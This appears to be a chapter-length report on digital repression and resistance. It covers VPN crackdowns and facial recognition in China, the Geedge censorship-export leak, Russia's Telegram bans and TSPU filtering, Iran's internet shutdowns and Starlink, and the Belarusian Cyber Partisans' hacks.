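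Almost 80 per cent of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed were in the arts, entertainment or sport, but by their second day these users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, also jumped, although those figures include readers outside China.

In both studies, people used the tools mainly for things other than news, and read about politics only when something prompted them to. This suggests that a government controls what most people read more effectively by making foreign sites inconvenient than by suddenly removing something they use every day. The evidence fits Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's view that controls need not be perfect. The tools matter a great deal to the minority who want uncensored news, but they have not ended the government's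 control over what most people read.

### From blocking tools to identifying users

The government has made VPNs harder for average users to get in recent years, according to ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (2026). Outsiders also now find it harder to estimate how many people still use them.

In autumn 2026, universities put more pressure on users. According to IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026), universities in several provinces held compulsory security meetings before a party leadership meeting in October. They demanded written pledges, warned of academic penalties and told students to report suspected violations.

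Some universities, hospitals and government departments have gone beyond warnings and bought monitoring equipment that identifies users by their real names, according to *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026), a timeline from China Digital Times, a site that archives censored Chinese material. The site's weekly digest, *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), draws on tender documents for systems to profile users, see through encryption, preserve evidence and punish violations. It concludes that the emphasis is gradually moving from blocking to investigating and catching people.

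The equipment may not do what officials request in tender documents. But a monitoring system can identify a VPN user without decrypting anything, by recognising the type of traffic and linking it to an account. In 2021 the national filter recognised the type of traffic by counting the ones in its binary data. Students can try another tool if one fails, but they may lose a scholarship if the university identifies them.

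### Cameras and facial recognition

Encryption doesn't hide a person's face from a street camera. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues examined whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

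When unrest in a prefecture, an area smaller than a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with more unrest might have bought more anyway, for instance because their economies were changing faster. To allow for this, the study isolated the part of unrest predictable from local weather, such as thunder and rain, and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China. The effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

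It was harder to test whether the technology works. Police buy it where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests. To avoid this, the study measured how strongly unrest responded to weather that normally makes it more likely. In prefectures where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, the response was a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect efficient local government.

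The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions it is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Unlike the weather, the police's earlier purchases are not random, so other differences between prefectures may have contributed. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Two of their other findings matter for the theory that rulers depend on cooperation. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and more of the recruits did desk work. Étienne de la Boétie argued that a tyrant relies on his subjects to spy for him, and cameras reduce the number he needs. The researchers also identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, so an engineer who refuses to build such a system is easy to replace. Two years after winning a first police contract that followed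 unrest, firms had released about 49 per cent more software and were three times as likely to start exporting.

Democracies use similar technology. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including a Chinese policing platform, British vans that scan faces and a network of American number-plate readers. They found some of the same problems under both kinds of government, such as police using data collected for other purposes and staff ignoring safeguards.

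### The Geedge leak

Chinese companies also export filtering technology. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded Geedge Networks in 2018. On 9 September 2025 four newsrooms published an investigation of the company's internal files. The newsrooms worked with Amnesty International, the Tor Project and other groups, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). Two days later the group Enlace Hacktivista put 572 gibibytes of material online, including source code and customer records. The source is anonymous, so the public does not know whether an employee copied the files or a hacker stole them.

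The files identify Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as foreign customers of Geedge. Lantern, which makes a circumvention tool and summarises censorship research, reports that Geedge's system can filter and slow traffic, block VPNs and shut down internet access. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that security agencies can use it to search for VPN users, and that software updates can give foreign customers features first tested in China. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), employees in China manage the systems remotely and share data about internet users in the customer countries with students at a Chinese research laboratory.

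The early technologists relied on software being easy to copy, and censors now benefit from this too. Russia developed its own filtering equipment, but a government that cannot do so can buy a finished system from Geedge. Driving out one supplier may not help much. After the Canadian firm Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, Geedge took over the national filter and apparently reused some of Sandvine's hardware, according to Lantern. In Myanmar, measurements showed that access to the circumvention tool Psiphon was very limited from June 2024 to March 2025.

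Researchers are still working through the files. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million working website names from them for *Geedge Cases*. Few of the files are lists of banned sites, so the researchers tested the names on networks in China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. In China they sent lookups to addresses where no machine exists, so any answer had to come from the filter. Across the four countries they found 298,955 blocked names that were missing from both of the lists censorship researchers use most.

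The files also contain lists of servers belonging to NordVPN and Psiphon, and describe a Geedge program that takes VPN apps apart to find the addresses they use. Developers can check the lists to see which of their servers Geedge had found and replace them, but Geedge can use the same program on the next version of the app.

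## Russia's bans on Telegram and Iran's internet shutdowns

Russia has banned the messaging app Telegram twice. The first ban began in 2018, and the number of Russians using the app doubled before the regulator gave up in 2020. The second took full effect in April 2026 and left Telegram almost unreachable without a tool to get around the filter. The app and its founder were the same both times, so comparing the two bans helps show what a state needs to block a popular service. Iran's government has gone further and repeatedly cut nearly the whole country off from the internet.

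Both cases fit the definition of misuse, although both governments say they are protecting national security. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's demand for the means to decrypt Telegram messages had violated the right to privacy. Iran's January 2026 shutdown cut about 90 million people off from the internet during protests in which many civilians died.

### Why the first ban failed

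Pavel Durov, the Russian programmer who founded Telegram, refused to give Russia's security service, the FSB, the keys to users' messages. On 13 April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block the app.

The regulator, Roskomnadzor, had no equipment of its own in the providers' networks. It published a list of banned sites and numerical addresses, and each provider blocked them in its own way. Telegram could therefore escape a block by changing addresses, and it did so whenever the regulator listed one. It rented servers from large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which have many thousands of customers.

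Roskomnadzor responded by blocking whole ranges of addresses. Within two days it had blocked more than two million addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Regulator Blocks Over 2M Amazon, Google IP Addresses After Telegram Ban* (2018). Most had nothing to do with Telegram. Fortune (2020) reported that the blocking accidentally cut Russians off from both companies' cloud services, and that university and national news sites went down.

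*The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021) describes how users also resisted by turning to VPNs, proxies and disguised connections. But Telegram is a company, and its ability to rent addresses that were too disruptive for Russia to block probably mattered more than volunteers' work. Ermoshina and Musiani also stress how heavily the Russian internet depended on foreign infrastructure.

The ban had little support even within the state. *In memoriam* (Pigman, 2020) found that the Kremlin's spokesman, several ministries and even the head of Roskomnadzor kept using Telegram. The app's Russian audience grew from about 15 million to 30 million. During the coronavirus outbreak, state bodies used it to inform the public, and members of parliament proposed a law to end the ban. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on 18 June 2020, praising Durov's readiness to fight terrorism and extremism. Durov had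 made much the same offer in 2018, so the praise was probably a way to save face.

### A filter inside every provider's network

By then the state was already building a better filtering system. The "sovereign internet" law, signed on 1 May 2019, required every provider to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls. Officials said it would protect the Russian internet from foreign threats. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) describes the law as a lesson learned from the failed Telegram ban.

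The Russian abbreviation for the equipment, TSPU, stands for "technical means of countering threats". Each box uses deep packet inspection, so it can recognise a banned service by its traffic as well as its address. Changing addresses therefore does little to help an app whose traffic the box can recognise. Roskomnadzor can also change what all the boxes block without asking the providers or publishing a list.

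*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) was the first detailed study of the system. The researchers sent traffic from home connections in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk to their own computers abroad. The boxes of all three providers blocked the same sites in the same ways, which pointed to central control. The providers' own filters were much less consistent. When the researchers tested 10,000 names recently added to the official list, one provider's filter blocked 1,302 and another's blocked 3,943, while the boxes blocked far more.

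The blocking boxes were also reliable. The researchers sent 20,000 forbidden requests to test each type of blocking. On two of the connections, at most 0.27 per cent got through. On the third, up to 2.19 per cent got through, because the traffic passed through only one box. If each box misses 2 per cent of requests independently, two boxes in a row would miss only 0.04 per cent.

To find out how widely Roskomnadzor had installed the boxes, the team sent requests split into fragments to four million Russian addresses. The boxes hold a packet's fragments until the last one arrives, but discard the whole packet if there are more than 45. A computer that answers a request in 45 fragments but not one in 46 is probably behind a box. More than a million of the addresses, in 650 networks, were behind at least one. About 70 per cent of those addresses were no more than two steps along the network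 from a box.

China spent decades building its filter at the few points where its networks meet. Russia has no such points and thousands of private providers, which should have made its internet hard to censor. But it left in place the separate routes that John Gilmore's argument relies on and, in less than three years, put a filtering box on each. Roya Ensafi, who co-wrote the study, estimated in the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019) that each box cost a few thousand dollars, and warned that other countries with similar networks could copy the system.

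### From Twitter to Telegram

The regulator moved from smaller targets to larger ones. In March 2021 it used the boxes to slow Twitter, and that December it began blocking Tor. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia slowed Twitter again, this time to about 700 bytes a second. At that speed, a two-megabyte photograph takes about 48 minutes to load. In March it blocked Twitter, Facebook and Instagram outright. It began slowing YouTube in 2024.

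Many people moved to Telegram as other services disappeared. The share of Russians who used it daily rose from 23 per cent before Instagram was blocked to 65 per cent in February 2026, according to Re: Russia's April 2026 analysis *The Second War with Telegram*.

By then Russia also had a replacement ready. In March 2025 the technology company VK released MAX, a messaging app that the government promotes. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) reports that some journalists and experts compare MAX to China's WeChat because they expect the state to use it for surveillance. Some officials seem to share this worry. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) cites a journalist's report that they were buying separate phones for the app.

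In August 2025 Russia's regulator restricted voice and video calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and in November it began to degrade all of WhatsApp's service. On 10 February 2026 it confirmed that it was slowing Telegram. In the first ten days of April, only 5 per cent of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN succeeded, according to OSW, a Polish research institute.

The table gives users in millions. The figures for August 2025 come from The Moscow Times (2025), those for June 2026 from Meduza (2026), and the daily figures from www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026).

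| App | Monthly users, August 2025 | Monthly users, June 2026 | Daily users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 97 | 63.5 | 25.6 |
| Telegram | 91 | 75.7 | 40.2 |
| MAX | 32.2 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Daily figures show the ban's effect best, because someone who manages to get onto Telegram only once a month still counts as a monthly user. Telegram's daily audience halved between January and May. By October, MAX had more than 90 million daily users, according to company figures in CNews' *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 миллионов пользователей* (2026).

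Estimates of Telegram's audience differ. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that the research firm Digital Budget found Telegram's monthly audience on Android phones grew from 91 million to 114 million in the year to September 2026. That would be more than three-quarters of Russia's population, even without counting iPhone users. The lower figures in the table are easier to believe, but they still mean that tens of millions of people use a banned app.

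### What the second ban costs

Most of these people need a VPN or another tool to get around the filter. In polls by the Levada Centre, the share of Russians who used VPNs rose from 23 per cent in early 2022 to 36 per cent in March 2026. Re: Russia estimates that the true figure is above 45 per cent, because some people will not admit to a pollster that they use one. Either figure is far above the estimates for China in the mid-2010s. Russians had used Telegram, Instagram and YouTube for years before losing access, and many looked for a way to regain it, as Chinese Instagram users did in 2014.

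Telegram helped them with an update that disguises its traffic as the Chrome browser's. The boxes also have limited capacity. By mid-March 2026 they were overloaded, according to industry sources cited by Re: Russia, and overloaded boxes let everything through, including traffic they normally block. The government plans to increase their capacity from 382 terabits a second in 2025 to 954 by 2030.

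Accidental damage is still a problem. On 3 April 2026 the apps of Russia's largest banks failed, and ticket gates in the Moscow metro stopped accepting cards. Durov and a Russian security specialist blamed the blocking of VPNs. The ban also hurt the government's supporters. Pro-government Telegram channels lost 40 per cent of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels, whose readers were more used to VPNs, lost 17 per cent. Pro-war bloggers complained about the ban because soldiers relied on Telegram.

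This kind of damage had made the regulator cut back its blocklist in 2018, but in 2026 the government kept blocking and made other companies help. In April large online shops began turning away customers who had a VPN switched on, after the digital minister told them to. Over the summer the authorities banned Russian hosting companies from serving VPNs. In July the FSB charged Durov in absentia with aiding terrorism, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026).

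The campaign was still growing in the autumn. After parliamentary elections in September, ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions within a week. The budget for the next three years includes nearly 60 billion roubles for filtering. The digital ministry hopes to use AI to block VPNs with 95 per cent effectiveness, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

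The ministry is also considering a monthly limit on each person's foreign traffic, which the boxes would enforce. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* explains that most VPN servers are abroad, so everything a VPN user does counts as foreign traffic, even visits to Russian websites. The ministry could therefore restrict VPN use without having to recognise the VPNs, however well their developers had disguised them. But many Russian pages load images or fonts from other countries, so the limit could also affect people who have never used a VPN.

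Foreign companies can also act as choke points against the Russian state. In June 2026, Apple removed MAX from its app store and stopped delivering its notifications. Russia's digital minister said Apple had given no explanation, and that between 25 and 30 per cent of the app's daily users had Apple devices. But in 2024 Apple removed some VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request.

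### How Iran cuts itself off

A disguised connection is useless if nothing can cross the border. Iran's international traffic passes through a small number of gateways that the state controls, so the government can stop almost all of it within hours. It did so twice in 2026, after three earlier shutdowns:

| Shutdown | Length | Loss at the worst point | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, protests over fuel prices | About a week | About 95 per cent of connectivity | Domestic websites and services |
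| Autumn 2022, protests after the death of Mahsa Amini | About two weeks of cuts, mostly in the evenings | Most mobile internet | Most fixed lines, though the state blocked Instagram and WhatsApp |
| June 2025, war with Israel | Several days | About 97 per cent of traffic | The domestic network and approved SIM cards |
| January 2026, mass protests | About 18 days | More than 99.99 per cent of traffic | Very little at first; some landline calls |
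| 28 February to 26 May 2026, war with Israel and the United States | 88 days | About 99 per cent of connectivity | The domestic network and state media |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because connectivity measures how many devices can get online and traffic measures how much data they send. After the 2026 wartime shutdown, for example, connectivity quickly returned to 86 per cent of its earlier level, while traffic was only about 40 per cent, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Most people could connect again, but slow speeds and blocked sites limited what they could do.

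Iran has also changed how it shuts down the internet. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. In 2019 Iran mainly withdrew these announcements, so the rest of the world had no route to its computers. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by the outage-monitoring project IODA, reports that this was no longer the main method in January 2026. A state that keeps the routes open and filters the traffic can reconnect chosen users while everyone else stays offline. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* recorded several universities briefly coming back online on 9 January.

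The January shutdown still looked rushed. It took down the domestic network and the approved SIM cards, which had both kept working in June 2025. By the wartime shutdown, the domestic network was working again. Filter.Watch (2026), which monitors Iranian censorship, believes the government is moving towards a permanent system of approved users and sites, in which the state grants access to the global internet as a privilege.

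Shutdowns are expensive, but the expense did not stop Iran from imposing a long one in wartime. In January an Iranian minister warned that the average online business could survive a shutdown for about 20 days, and said that around ten million people worked in the digital economy, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. The state restored some access just before then, but a month later it began a shutdown more than four times as long. In October 2026 a government spokesperson acknowledged that officials were still deliberately slowing the internet, RFE/RL's Persian service reported.

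### Smuggled Starlink terminals

Starlink, a satellite network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, avoids the state's gateways. A user needs a dish about the size of a pizza box and a clear view of the sky. Iran has not licensed the service, so people smuggle the dishes in. Estimates of the number in the country in early 2026 were in the tens of thousands. Under a law passed in 2025, owning or using a dish can bring up to two years in prison, and a court can impose the death penalty if it finds that the user was helping an enemy state.

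Even 50,000 terminals, each shared by ten people, would serve only about one in 180 Iranians. That is far too few to keep the country online, but enough to send out news and videos of a crackdown.

Iran has tried to jam Starlink terminals. A terminal uses GPS to work out its position, so a transmitter that drowns out GPS can disrupt it. In October 2026 the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Centre said a January operation against the terminals had been completely successful, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). That is probably an exaggeration. Users reported serious interference at the time, but Starlink remained one of the few ways to get online.

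A deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, seemed less confident. On 30 September he said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes versions of the remark that circulated online. Hakami was arguing against Starlink terminals, so he had a reason to exaggerate the threat. But cutting the power would harm the government far more than an internet shutdown does now.

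This possible constraint depends on one foreign company. Volunteers smuggle and hide the terminals, but SpaceX, a major contractor to the American military, decides who can connect. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. *Iran Used Starlink In Attacks On US Forces, Leaving Elon Musk Furious* (Outlook India, November 2026) relayed a report that Iran had used the network against American troops. If the report is true, SpaceX has a strong reason to restrict service in Iran, which could cut off ordinary users.

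The Iranian state broadcaster, PressTV, makes a similar point for its own purposes. Its *Starlink* (2026) calls the network a choke point that Iran cannot risk, and says Israel has admitted smuggling terminals into the country. Foreign involvement also makes it easier for prosecutors to treat as a spy someone who only wanted to phone a relative.

### What changed after 2018

The second Telegram ban worked better mainly because the state now controlled a filter on nearly every route, so the regulator no longer had to guess which of Amazon's addresses Telegram was using that day. This was true even though methods of evading a ban had improved. In 2018 Telegram mostly just had to change addresses, but by 2026 it was imitating a browser, and far more Russians had a VPN.

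The state's control of the network was one of several changes after 2018. At that time Russia had no domestic app that could replace Telegram, and officials were unwilling to stop using Telegram themselves. MAX later gave most users an alternative, and the wartime government was more willing to tolerate failing bank apps and angry supporters.

Developers have still made the ban less complete and more expensive. The ban has largely succeeded if its aim was to move most daily conversation to an app that the state can influence, but it has not stopped people reading Telegram. That is why the ministry is now considering limits on all foreign traffic. Such limits would bring Russia closer to Iran, where the state can cut off almost everyone, however good their software is.

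## Hackers in the Belarusian opposition

Some opponents of the Belarusian government have broken into its computers, whereas Russians and Iranians have mostly tried to keep using services that their governments block. Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, claimed victory in August 2020 in an election that the United States and other countries consider fraudulent. By March 2021, police had arrested more than 33,000 people in a crackdown on the protests that followed. Police used phone location data and facial recognition to find participants, according to *Operational methods and surveillance*, a report from the European Union's asylum agency. This fits the definition of misuse because the state was punishing people for peaceful protest.

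### A hacking group without a leader

About 15 Belarusian IT specialists formed the Cyber Partisans in September 2020. *'The regime is bleeding brains'* (Somerville, 2021) reported that only three or four of them did the hacking and had taught themselves over the previous year. Members do not know one another's real names, and they decide on strategy by voting. According to The Record's *How Belarusian hacktivists are using digital tools to fight back*, a member can write code for an attack without knowing its target, so that an arrested member has little to reveal.

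The Belarus Cyber Partisans' first actions were mostly pranks. DFRLab's *Lukashenka’s regime confused about Belarus Cyber Partisans’ activity* (2020) describes how they added Lukashenko and the interior minister to the ministry's most-wanted list.

More serious attacks required inside knowledge, which came from people who had left the state's service. ByPol, a group of former police officers, told the hackers how to get into some of the systems and helped them interpret what they found. Gene Sharp counted skills and knowledge among the sources of a ruler's power. In Belarus, people who stopped serving the ruler also took their knowledge to his opponents.

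Outsiders wondered whether a foreign government was behind the group. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger, who followed its activities, concluded in Good Authority in 2022 that it was probably a small, independent group with strong ties to Belarus. By 2024 it was giving stolen data to Ukrainian intelligence, and donations allowed some members to hack full-time.

### The interior ministry's files

In July 2021 the Cyber Partisans announced that they had taken more than five terabytes of data from the interior ministry. They claimed to have passport records for every citizen, including officers of the KGB (the Belarusian security service), and hundreds of thousands of hours of wiretapped calls.

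For Current Time's *Seeking Change, Anti-Lukashenka Hackers Seize Senior Belarusian Officials’ Personal Data*, reporters tested the hackers' claim to have passport data by giving them the names and birth dates of two people who had agreed to take part. Within minutes the hackers sent back both people's passport details, addresses and workplaces, and four photographs of one of them that had never been online. The hackers clearly had real passport records, although a test on two people cannot show that they had everyone's.

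The records also covered 1.4 million people who had died since 2010. Current Time's analysts used this data to estimate that 32,000 more people than normal died between March 2020 and March 2021. The official Covid death toll was 2,247. Excess deaths include deaths from other causes, but the official figure could be right only if those causes accounted for more than nine-tenths of the excess.

Some of the recordings came from the ministry's internal telephone system, which had apparently been taping its own officials. In one, a policeman laughs while describing how he dragged a woman out of her car by the hair and, with two colleagues, beat her. ByPol helped to authenticate the files, but it was the hackers' ally, so the government's reaction is better evidence that the breach was serious. In August 2021 Lukashenko told officials who could not protect information on their computers to "go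 back to paper media". Paper files would be much harder for a police state to search, but it is unclear how many officials obeyed.

### Trains, flights and statistics

The group later began disrupting systems as well as copying data from them. It carried out the last two attacks in the table with Silent Crow, a pro-Ukrainian group whose members are unknown.

| Target | What the hackers claimed | What others confirmed |
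|---|---|---|
| Belarusian Railway, January 2022 | They encrypted servers, databases and workstations | The railway reported that "technical reasons" had stopped online ticket sales |
| Belarusian Railway, February 2022 | They disabled routing and switching equipment and stopped trains in three places | In March the railway opened 50 more ticket offices while it restored its systems |
| Aeroflot, July 2025 | They spent a year in the Russian airline's network and destroyed about 7,000 servers | Russian prosecutors confirmed a cyberattack; the airline cancelled more than 100 flights |
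| Rosstat, October 2026 | They spent six months in the Russian statistics agency's network, stole data and wiped servers | The agency confirmed an attack but said it had found no evidence of a leak |

In January 2022 Russian troops were arriving in Belarus for what was officially an exercise. The hackers offered to unlock the railway's files if the troops left and the government freed certain political prisoners. Neither happened, and a month later Russia used Belarus as a base to invade Ukraine. CyberScoop's *Details emerge on hack of Belarusian Railways and the group behind it* reports that some ticketing systems were working again within two days.

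*Hackers in Belarus claim to have disrupted trains* (Gallagher, 2022) reported the second attack, which was meant to slow the army down, three days into the invasion. The group said the attack forced traffic control in Minsk and Orsha into manual operation, so that trains would run slowly but not crash. ByPol's supporters were setting fire to railway equipment in the same period. A former railway employee said in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2022) that the two campaigns together had disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March, but Gallagher could not verify this. Emily Ferris of the London defence institute RUSI thought the loss of automatic signalling must have contributed to Russia's difficulties in the north, but could not separate the effect of the sabotage from that of poor Russian planning. The attacks therefore probably helped Ukraine, but nobody can measure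 how much.

The Aeroflot attack affected about 20,000 passengers. Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot's aftermath* (2025) cites an estimate that the airline lost 259 million roubles, roughly $3 million. By the next day, 93 per cent of flights were back on schedule, according to Airways Magazine. If the hackers did destroy 7,000 servers, the airline evidently replaced the essential ones quickly or flew without them.

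Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*, could not verify the group's claims about Rosstat, including that it stole figures on Russian military deaths. If the hackers publish those figures and researchers can authenticate them, their release could matter more than the wiping of the servers, as happened with the figures on Covid deaths.

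Intrusion's great advantage over refusal is that a few people can do it without persuading anyone else. But it depends on the other side's poor security. The group's spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, said that the railway was still using Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. The hackers found Rosstat better protected than Aeroflot. They also have to keep working to maintain their access to networks. Shemetovets said in The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war* that they would probably lose some of it if they took a week off.

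The attacks on transport have little to do with limiting surveillance. The group carried them out to help Ukraine, because it believes that Lukashenko depends on Russia and will not fall until Russia is weaker. The stolen files are more relevant to whether hackers can restrain a state.

### Who gains and who suffers from stolen records

After the police used facial recognition on protesters, ByPol built its own system from 10 million stolen passport and driving-licence photographs and ran it on videos of officers attacking demonstrators. Exiles use the same system to check newcomers they suspect of spying. The hackers also help vet volunteers for the Kalinouski Regiment, a unit of Belarusians fighting for Ukraine.

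Journalists have used the data for investigations that reach beyond Belarus. The hackers gave border-crossing records to the investigative group Bellingcat, which used them to expose a Russian spy who had posed as a Latin American jewellery maker. Spies can change their names and addresses more easily than their faces, so this exposure may be the longest-lasting damage the group has done to the security services.

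The hackers also hoped that officers who feared exposure would be less violent. Nikolai Kvantaliani, a Belarusian digital-security expert, thought the leak might have this effect. There is no good evidence that it did, and arrests continued.

The same methods can hurt innocent people. If ByPol's software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of 10 million photographs would produce ten false matches on average, and any of those people could end up on a public list of torturers or spies. The group has also published a map with what it said were the home addresses of 500 state employees, whose families live there too. It argued that officials in "ironed shirts" might deserve punishment for doing nothing, a much looser standard than having beaten someone.

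The group says it publishes data only about people connected with the government and keeps the rest encrypted on an offline computer, but no court or regulator can check whether it does. Andriy Baranovych of the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, another hacking group, praised the breach but worried that fraudsters might get hold of the database. The added risk may be modest, since Current Time found that criminals were already selling such information about Belarusians for $50 a person.

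The hackers' interest in Russia has increased the number of bystanders affected. In October 2026 the group admitted breaking into the Moscow health department's network in 2023. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Belarusian hacktivists spent two years inside Russian healthcare network, researchers say* that the Russian security firm Solar found the intruders had accessed sensitive medical data. Solar belongs to a state-controlled company, so it has a reason to stress the harm, but the hackers themselves claimed administrator-level access.

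Even a harmless prank can be hard to control. On 27 March 2026 the Cyberpartisans put patriotic pictures on the National Library's website, and readers could not search the catalogue online for days afterwards. The group replied that it had changed only the pictures and that government supporters had broken the site (Nasha Niva, *«Cyberpartisans» criticized for hacking National Library website*, 2026).

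### How the state replied

In November 2021 Belarus's Supreme Court declared the Cyber Partisans and ByPol terrorist organisations. The government could not arrest anonymous hackers, most of whom were abroad, so it pressured people it could reach. Security agents searched the home of the 68-year-old mother of Aliaksandr Azarau, a ByPol member in Warsaw, and police visited people who phoned her. Shemetovets, who lives in New York and is on the government's terrorist list, has cut ties with her family for their safety.

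Labelling opponents extremist was the government's easiest way to suppress them. By April 2026 it had declared 353 organisations "extremist formations", most of them civil-society groups, according to the EUAA. Individuals on a separate list of extremists can have their bank accounts frozen, and cannot work in schools, hospitals or the civil service. A label can also turn an ordinary online chat into evidence of a crime. A lawyer from the Belarusian rights group Viasna told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Newsday, that the authorities had designated 22 chat groups used by prisoners' relatives.

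The state's most damaging intrusion was against Belaruski Hajun, a Telegram project that collected sightings of Russian troops from the public. In February 2025 security forces got into the chat where it received these messages. They began arresting people who had sent photographs or videos, and the project closed. Reform.news' *Another Detention Reported In “Hajun Case”* reports that at least 200 people were known to have been convicted by June 2026, and that the true number is considerably higher. Hajun received reports from all over the country in one place. The Cyber Partisans split up their knowledge to avoid this danger, but doing so is much harder for a project that asks the public for help.

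Police also search phones. Viasna's lawyer described a new practice of arresting people, hacking their phones and computers, and only then deciding on charges. Security forces also run fake chatbots that imitate opposition ones and collect the details of anyone who writes to them. To counter phone searches, the Cyber Partisans offer an altered version of Telegram. Entering a decoy password opens the app normally but deletes chats the user chose in advance. This helps only if the police do not recognise the app, and it cannot recall messages already sent to a chatbot that security forces control.

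### Where the two sides stand in 2026

Lukashenko is still president. On 15 September 2026, Belarusian rights groups counted 912 political prisoners, according to Pozirk's *Rights groups name 11 new political prisoners* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Twenty-Five Political Prisoners Released, Deported from Belarus* (2026) reports that 25 former prisoners arrived in Lithuania that week after the government released and deported them. In November, Viasna did not know the whereabouts of 139 prisoners, almost one in six.

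Negotiations with the United States and other countries have freed hundreds of prisoners since mid-2024. The American envoy, John Coale, put the figure at 700 to 800, although RFE/RL noted that this was well above the 500 mentioned earlier. The hackers' 2022 ransom demand freed nobody. Repression has continued during the talks, and rights groups cited in Pozirk's *Rights groups* (2026) describe it as more covert than before.

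The exiled opposition is also under attack online. CPJ's *7 exiled Belarusian media sites hit by DDoS attacks* reports that attackers flooded the news site Pozirk with 14.38 billion requests in 12 hours in May 2026. The security company Cloudflare blocked more than 99 per cent of them, but the 41 million that got through took the site almost completely offline. In the same month, attackers flooded the platform exiles were using to elect the Coordination Council, an opposition assembly. Editors blame the Belarusian authorities, but nobody has proved who was responsible.

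Russia's Supreme Court banned the Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow as extremist in July 2026. Kommersant reported that the court's reasons included their cooperation with the Ukrainian armed forces. The Rosstat attack three months later suggests the ban did not deter them. The hackers have made Belarusian officials easier to identify and probably forced the state to spend more on security, which counts as a constraint if it lasts. They have not stopped the government from using technology to find and imprison its critics.

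### Resistance movements in other countries

The Belarusian opposition is one of many recent movements that have failed to remove a government. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth examined campaigns since 1900 that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. In the 2010s, below 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns became less successful, but their relative advantage over violent ones grew.

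Chenoweth suggests several causes. Governments have learned from one another how to deal with protest. Campaigns have also become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. They rely more on street marches and less on strikes, which do a government more harm. Social media lets crowds gather before anyone has built an organisation to direct them, and makes participants easier to watch. More movements have a violent fringe, which can put off supporters.

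The Belarusian protests began after Chenoweth's data end, and they only partly fit the explanation. Estimates for the largest marches in Minsk reach about 200,000 people, or 2 per cent of the country's population, well above the recent average. But the size of the marches alone was not enough while the police and army stayed loyal.

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, examines how governments use digital repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and similar controls. Of the 91 dictatorships it covers between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. Governments that increased it also tended to use more torture and killing, so digital tools do not seem to have replaced violence.

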